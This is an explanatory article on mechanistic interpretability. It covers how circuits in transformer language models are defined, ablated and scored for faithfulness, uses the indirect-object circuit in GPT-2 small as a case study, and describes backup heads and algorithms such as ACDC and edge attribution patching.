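# Small circuits in neural networks: how partial tracing keeps explanations readable, and how faithful the results are

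## What a circuit is, and why tracing every connection gives an unreadable result

A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on examples. Nobody writes down the rules the trained network follows, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover them by examining the network's internal parts. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a part of a network, usually small, that researchers propose is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject.

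Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, defined a circuit more exactly. They treated a language model as a computational graph, in which each node computes something and edges are the routes by which one node affects another. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges. The researcher chooses what counts as a node, which can be a whole block of the network or a single neuron. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) notes that this choice depends on how detailed an explanation the researcher wants. A circuit is therefore specific to the behaviour being explained and the size of the nodes, and changing either can give a different circuit.

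### The parts of a transformer

Research on circuits in language models is mostly about transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

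The computation begins by turning each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads from the sum and adds its own result. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

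r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) the output of its MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the residual stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer writes there stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

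An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at that position and each earlier one. The match between query and key determines how strongly the head attends to each position. The head then copies a transformed version of the information there, the "value", to the current position. Which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them are separable computations, so researchers often trace them separately. Each head works with only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

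The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and typically has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's values and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales what the neuron adds back to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They are also the harder part to explain. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analyzed and called this a major weakness of their work.

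### Counting the connections

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards. Researchers still use it heavily, partly because it is the only model that all the established circuit-finding methods support (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*). It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs. There are far more connections between these nodes, because each node adds to the same running sum and so has an edge to every node in every later layer.

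Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges, a total that can be calculated from the architecture. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and edges into each input count separately. A head in the first layer can receive only the token embedding, so it has 3 incoming edges. A head in the last layer can receive the embedding and the outputs of 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs. That is 144 sources, so it has 3 × 144 = 432 incoming edges. Across all layers, the heads have 31,320 incoming edges, the MLPs have 1,014 and the final output has 157.

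This graph treats a head as one node wherever in the sentence it acts. To distinguish a head acting on the second name from the same head acting on the last word, a circuit needs a copy of each node at every position, with edges between positions. On short sentences about two named people, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counted about 593,000 edges on average for GPT-2 small. For Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the count was 25.7 million.

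An explanation usually has to follow pathways, which are chains of edges from the input to the output, and there are far more pathways than edges. At a single token position in GPT-2 small, a pathway can go through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16, pathways over 12 layers. Reading one per second would take about three billion years. The pathway count leaves out movement between positions and treats a head's three inputs as one.

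A complete list would not be an explanation either. If every layer were linear, the network's output would be an exact sum with one term for each pathway. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) gives the general case, in which a linear network of L blocks expands into 2^L pathways that can be studied separately. In a real transformer the neurons are nonlinear. An MLP's response to two inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each, so the pathways have no separate contributions that simply add up. Elhage and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying transformers with only attention heads, and they wrote out every term for a one-layer model. They compared the result to a giant table of regression weights. They wrote that no mystery remained about the algorithm, but that there was "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head".

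There is some evidence that most pathways matter little. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image-recognition networks with a similar running sum. They found that in a 110-layer network, most of the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights during training) came from pathways only 10 to 34 layers deep. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested all 28,512 possible connections from one attention head to another in GPT-2 and found that 1,051 of them, under 4%, were statistically significant. That still leaves over a thousand edges, even with the MLPs excluded, and a map like this shows only which heads have the wiring to communicate, so it can't identify the connections that matter for a given sentence.

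### Features, superposition and interference weights

Heads and MLPs are large units, so a circuit made of them can show where a computation happens but only vaguely what it computes. Single neurons are smaller units, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that represents a concept, and it can be spread over many neurons.

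The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d perpendicular directions, so with more than d features, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of others, which is called interference. For example, if three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, and only the first is active, at strength 1, a reading of the second gives −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this error completely if only one feature is active at a time, but when several are active, the errors mix with the real values. Superposition therefore works well for a network if its features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active.

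Researchers have not settled how far superposition describes large models. They have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions than features, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats this as direct evidence. The number of features is limited evidence on its own, because researchers decide in advance how many the extracting network may learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

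Moving from neurons to features makes the nodes easier to name but the edges much harder to interpret. The number of possible weights between features grows as the square of the number of features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reported in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that Anthropic was training sets of tens of millions of features and might eventually need billions. Ten million features allow 10^14 ordered pairs. Many of the weights are also meaningless. Because features share the dimensions of the residual stream, a useful weight between two features creates accidental weights, called interference weights, between others that point in partly similar directions. In their toy models, Olah and colleagues could produce cases where useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not cleanly remove the interference.

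In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer and four heads. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a second network that approximates the MLP's computation using a few active features. They then multiplied the weight matrices to get the direct weight between every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights.

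The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which requires predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet one of those weights, the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token, favours "utions". In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the prediction worse. It does little damage in practice because other parts of the model outweigh it, but someone who tried to read the model by listing its largest weights would find this one at the top.

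Turner and colleagues scored each weight by effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's output would change without it, and by helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises when the weight is removed. The "utions" weight had an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than the strongest weights from the same token, and sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place. A weight's raw size was an unreliable guide. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as expected, but a feature for the endings of French and other European words had some of its largest on Arabic script.

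Deleting the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of prediction error) from 3.38, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which implies about 158 million helpful weights in a model with a single layer. Counting only the statistically clear cases still leaves tens of millions. Even the looser standard of keeping 90% of the total measured help would require about 2.4% of the weights, or some 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. That estimate also assumes that effects measured one weight at a time hold when many weights are removed together. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of basic units would give a sparser picture. With the units they had, removing interference was not enough to make even this model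 readable as a whole.

Olah and colleagues had earlier cautioned that interference weights are a real part of the network and may help explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool it. They thought safety research could probably ignore these weights, but were not fully convinced. Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights, since the graphs cover only the features active on one prompt.

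### Switching parts off

When the whole graph is unreadable, researchers need a way to tell which parts a behaviour depends on. The basic method is ablation, in which they replace a node's activation with an uninformative value, run the model and see what changes. They test a circuit by ablating everything outside it.

The uninformative value can be chosen in different ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. If a node's activation always lies between 9 and 11, later layers may have come to depend on the constant 10, and zero ablation removes that constant along with the variation that carries information. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and suggested this as the likely cause. They used mean ablation, which replaces the node's activation with its average over some set of inputs. Their task depended on which of two names a sentence repeats, and they took the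 average over sentences with three unrelated names. After this ablation, a head that writes a name into the residual stream still contributes the information that a name is present, but not which name it is. An average over the task's own sentences would have kept too much of the information they wanted to remove.

Resample ablation takes the replacement value from a run on another input. Researchers run the model on "The key on the cabinet", store the activations, and copy them into a run on "The keys on the cabinet". Copying activations between runs is also called patching. Hanna and colleagues applied it to edges, so a node can receive the outputs of some earlier nodes from the current run and the outputs of others from the other run. If z(u) is the output of an earlier node u in the current run and z′(u) is its output in the other run, the receiving node's input is the sum of z(u) over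 edges inside the circuit plus the sum of z′(u) over edges outside it.

One argument for resampling is that zeros and averages can push a model into states that no real input would produce. Conmy and colleagues credit this argument to Chan and colleagues, but they preferred resampling because more interpretability projects had used it. In their own experiments on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, however, their search algorithm recovered the correct circuit perfectly with zero ablation and did poorly with resampling. Chen and colleagues use zero ablation by default because they look for subgraphs that can do a task on their own, and substituted activations may leave useful information in place. A claim that a circuit "works" is therefore incomplete without the kind of ablation used to test it.

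### Faithfulness and completeness

A common measure of performance on a task is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. A logit difference of 0 means the model assigns both answers the same probability. At 3, the right answer is about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3 ≈ 20.

Write m for average performance, M for the full model, C for the circuit alone (with everything outside it ablated) and ∅ for the model with every node ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measured faithfulness as

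faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

which is the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves. The term m(∅) corrects for a head start: a fully ablated model may still lean towards one answer, and the circuit should get no credit for that. Completeness uses the same formula on everything outside the circuit, written C̄:

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A lower completeness score is better, despite the name. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the rest of the model should perform the task no better than the fully ablated model. Arora and colleagues use both formulas and describe a perfect circuit as having faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

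Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the circuit alone 2.7, the rest of the model 0.6, and the fully ablated model 0. Faithfulness is 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2. The circuit preserves nine tenths of the performance, but a fifth remains without it, so something outside the circuit can also produce part of the behavior. The two scores add up to 1.1. They need not add up to 1, because a model can contain two mechanisms that each do the same work. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some nodes reduce the logit difference, and a circuit that leaves them out may outperform the full model.

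The word "completeness" has other senses in this literature. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset K of the circuit is removed from both. They give the example of a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only the first gets a perfect faithfulness score, but removing that circuit from both sides leaves nothing in the explanation while the model still performs. The formula above is the single test where K is the whole circuit. Wang's version also includes every partial removal, and a circuit of 26 nodes has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can only sample them. Chen and colleagues instead report the accuracy of the graph left after the circuit is removed. When the task is a choice between two names,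 the desired accuracy is near 50%, the level of guessing. Arora and colleagues also use the word for a property of their scoring method that keeps the total attribution score the same from layer to layer, which has no bearing on whether a circuit leaves anything out.

Hanna and colleagues expected larger circuits to be more faithful but less interpretable. They aimed for circuits that kept 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of performance, which in GPT-2 small still means roughly 325 to 650 edges. Marks and colleagues went further towards readability in a case study of verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model. They cut the circuit to 86 nodes to keep labelling by hand manageable, which lowered its faithfulness to 0.21. A circuit cut to a readable size can also keep a high score and still give a wrong account of the computation, because both formulas compare only outputs.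 Working in the same way as the model is a further requirement, called mechanistic faithfulness.

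## GPT-2 small and the indirect object: a circuit traced by hand

Wang and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, traced a circuit in GPT-2 small from the output back to the input. The circuit performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

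That figure compares only two words. The model assigned the right name an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the same model got the right word about 80% of the time. The circuit therefore explains why the model prefers Mary to John, but not why it produces a name at all.

One can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something like this, and which attention heads do it.

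### Tracing back from the output

They looked only at attention heads, because the task depends on moving information between words, and treated the MLPs as part of the connections between heads. Ablating a head shows its total effect, including effects that pass through other heads. To isolate a single connection they introduced path patching, which measures how a "sender" head affects the output through its direct connection to a chosen "receiver". It takes four runs of the model:

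1. Run the original sentence and store all activations.
2. Run a copy of the sentence with three unrelated names, and store those activations too.
3. Run the original again, with the sender's output taken from the three-name copy and every other head held at its original output. Record what the receiver would compute.
4. Run the original once more with the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

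Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks any route that passes through another head. If the logit difference drops sharply, the connection carries information needed for the task.

The search began with the model's final output as the receiver. Three late-layer heads, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, strongly raised the logit difference (the first number is the layer, counting from 0, and the second is the head). From the sentence's last word, these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and the more strongly they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower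 the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called these negative name movers and speculated that they reduce the loss when the model is wrong by making its predictions less confident.

The next receiver was the name movers' queries, which help determine where they attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered here. When Wang and colleagues patched them, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they named the four S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence. These heads attend to the second "John" and send the name movers two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. By patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues could change each signal separately. The results roughly fit a sum:

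logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary" with both intact. The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal.

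One step earlier in the circuit, the S-inhibition heads get their information from heads acting at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", using information that previous-token heads have left at that word. An induction head usually continues a repeated sequence by raising the logit of B after "A B … A". In this circuit its output points to where "John" first appeared, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

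| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
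| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the output mainly when the name movers are ablated |

The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. It uses each one only at particular words, so it contains 1.1% of the possible head-position pairs. The MLPs remain unexplained. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

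Path patching in this form tests one connection at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to test any set of pathways together. Their method rewrites the network so that each pathway has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

which they rewrite as

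G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose a researcher claims that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output. Then changing x₃ to a different input while keeping the other three copies the same should not change the result. To test a larger hypothesis, the researcher changes the input to every pathway outside the proposed set and measures how much the output changes.

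Researchers tested the standard account of induction, in which induction heads read from one previous-token head, on a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, the account scored 28.2%. Adding further pathways, including some that pick up several recent words instead of one, raised the score to 73.5%. The short account was easy to state but missed most of the behaviour, even in a model far simpler than GPT-2 small.

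### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers and some of the weaker heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so by faithfulness alone it was a better explanation than the original circuit, which had twice as many heads.

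They therefore relied on completeness, which they defined strictly as the circuit and the full model still behaving alike after the same heads are removed from both. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the 13-head circuit did not. They then searched for the sets whose removal caused the largest mismatch, adding one head at a time. The gaps reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the larger circuit did about as badly as the smaller one. These sets mixed heads from several classes (one consisted of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads), so they gave little hint of what was missing.

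Minimality is the requirement that a circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For each head v, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K of other heads such that, with K already gone, removing v still changed the score:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. Removing head 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads cut it from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but a small change was enough to pass, since two of the backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of its original value. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. Name mover 9.6 passed because removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

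The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John, the wrong name, had no such effect (0.4%). Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. But the examples provide a different kind of evidence from the scores, because they test the proposed mechanism on new sentences with nothing ablated.

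### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the right name. The researchers classed eight heads as backups, using a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers also became less negative, and one of them began to increase the logit difference.

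They suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. When they ablated a whole attention layer while the model completed factual statements, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. So dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

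Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The repair was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream according to its size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, even if no other component takes over the head's function.

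This redundancy interferes with the usual way of finding a circuit. Ablating a name mover does little damage because the backups compensate, and ablating a backup does little damage because the name movers still work, so testing heads one at a time underrates both. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this on the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their sentences, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

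Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head under any method that scores each head separately in the intact model. They instead ablate the known heads first, then rank the others by how much the effect of ablating each one has grown. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They then compared how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The responses differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups, 0.30 when it had Wang's eight, and 0.24 when it had the eight heads ranked highest by the new method. Adding eight random heads did not reduce the difference.

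With this method, the researcher has to specify which heads have failed, and a different set of failures may activate different backups. Checking one set can't prove that a circuit is complete, and there are too many sets to check them all. Including the backups also complicates the explanation by adding eight heads that contribute little to the model's normal answer.

Researchers still disagree about whether backups "switch on" at all. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that they don't. The researchers varied a signal's strength in steps instead of deleting it, mostly in four larger models judging whether statements were true. If later components switched on when the signal was lost, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. For most components it changed along a straight line, even at strengths close to normal. Many of them were counterweights,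 whose contribution rises as the main signal weakens. In Wang's circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Gong's figures are partly consistent with this, since the backups were already contributing 0.57 before anything was ablated. But three of the ten heads did not fit, and the detailed evidence comes from a different task.

Components often oppose one another in undamaged models too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this tendency does not explain its backup heads.

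### The same circuit under other tests

The 87% score depends on many choices about how to run the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested Wang's circuit with different procedures.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
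|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate heads outside the circuit at every word, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the mean | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher |
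| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges is especially awkward because Wang and colleagues found their circuit by tracing connections but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes leaves every connection between the 26 heads working, including those that are not part of the explanation. Ablating edges at the specified positions is closer to what they had proposed, and it gave a median score well over 100%. With only the proposed connections intact, the model favours the right name more strongly than it normally does, so the circuit is missing something that weakens this preference.

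The last row of the table concerns how scores are combined across sentences. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 out of 4.5, or 89%. Scoring each sentence separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the totals, a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already warned lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Miller and colleagues found that this was a real problem, because the circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences, where scores were widely spread and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

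Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and testing at specific positions if the circuit is defined at specific positions. The replacement value has no single right answer because it partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit that passes must also include the parts that determine that a name should come next.

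The same point explains why Conmy and colleagues' algorithm seemed to do poorly with resampling on tiny compiled transformers. One of those models has an edge that carries only token positions. Positions are the same in every input, so the circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which erases them, but not under resampling, which leaves them unchanged. Conmy and colleagues had scored the algorithm against the circuit needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under resampling instead, the algorithm recovered it perfectly.

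Later researchers kept Wang's criteria and described their tests more explicitly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still assesses circuits on four measures that it credits to Wang and colleagues, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites Miller and colleagues in calling faithfulness "notoriously fragile". *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resampling throughout and reports that under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while a third kept 0.92. Circuit size also depends on the target score. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a conventionally trained model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness on the indirect-object task and 16,000 to reach 95%.

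The task became a standard benchmark. Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search and checked the result against Wang's circuit, and other researchers later found nearly disjoint circuits that perform the same task. The hand-traced circuit is now so well known that OpenAI's GPT-5 can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints one such description, which gets the main classes of heads right but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be recalling it from training.

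## Algorithms that choose which connections to keep

Wang and colleagues used their own judgement to decide which connection to test next. Conmy and colleagues noticed that most circuit studies follow the same three steps. Researchers pick a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide what counts as a node, and then patch activations until they have removed every connection they can. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step, but a person still has to work out what the remaining nodes do.

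Their algorithm and its successors start from the full graph, which has about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and return a subset of those edges. They differ mainly in how they estimate each edge's contribution, which determines how long they take and which errors they tend to make.

### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) compares the pruned graph's output with the full model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical. If the model is certain of "Mary" and the pruned graph gives "Mary" and "John" equal probability, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The algorithm works as follows:

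1. Start with the full graph and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn. Replace the value on one edge with its value from a run on another sentence, and measure the divergence again.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it.

With a threshold of τ = 0.05, the algorithm drops an edge if removing it raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12. The next test starts from 0.12, and if removing another edge would raise the divergence to 0.20, the algorithm keeps that edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

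In one test, the model had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the hand-traced circuit. On the indirect-object task, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang's circuit. That run took 8 minutes on one GPU, using 50 sentences from a single template and a simplified graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. On the more detailed graph, which does separate them, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours, because every edge needs its own pass through the model.

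ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer. Removing a negative name mover head raises the logit difference, so a search that maximizes logit difference never keeps one. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at very low thresholds. At τ ≈ 0.004 it kept 443 edges, including some to heads not in Wang's circuit. Those edges could be ACDC's mistakes or omissions from Wang's circuit, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that hand-traced circuits are not a fully reliable standard.

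ACDC's results also depend on its settings. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated the edges in a hand-traced circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the year task, it scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the task's own measure, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with the task's own measure, so a measure that scores poorly across thresholds can still produce one impressive circuit. On another task, the result depended on the order in which ACDC tested the heads, because it never retests an edge it has dropped.

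Agreement with a hand-traced circuit is weak evidence of faithfulness. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, ACDC found a 34-edge circuit very similar to a hand-traced one with 37 edges. The full model's average logit difference was 0.48, but the hand-traced circuit's was −1.6 and ACDC's was −1.7, so both circuits gave wrong answers higher logits than correct ones on average. ACDC needed 258 of the model's 1,377 edges to reach 0.58.

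An algorithm could also find a circuit where none exists. To check for this, Conmy and colleagues shuffled weights in trained networks, which destroyed the behaviour, and ran the search again. Every method did worse on the shuffled networks, as it should. Two older pruning methods still made some progress there under zero ablation, which suggests they are more prone to this error than ACDC.

### Edge attribution patching: scoring every edge from gradients

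Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge from node u to node v the score

score = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇ᵥL

where z(u) is u's output on the original sentence and z′(u) is its output on the other sentence. L is a loss that rises as the model gets worse at the task, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient, the rate at which L changes as v's input changes. If patching would raise a value from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges, however many there are. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, so edges that work against the right answer can survive.

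Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered hand-traced circuits better than earlier methods, including ACDC, on average across their tasks. But EAP's estimate assumes that the loss changes along a straight line. Suppose the loss is L = max(0, 1 − x), where x is the value an edge carries, which is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the other. Patching the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

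Hanna and colleagues addressed this problem with EAP-IG, which borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It runs the model on several blends of the two inputs and averages the gradients:

score = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to m

Here s and s′ are the token embeddings of the original and the other sentence, and m is the number of blends. In the example, if x changes in proportion to the blend and m = 5, the blends give x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these points are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. Multiplying by the change in x, −2, gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough, so the method needs about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP.

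Averaging gradients over the blended inputs also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. This loss doesn't work with EAP, which takes its gradient only when the model is running normally. At that point the model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is 0 and every edge gets a score of 0.

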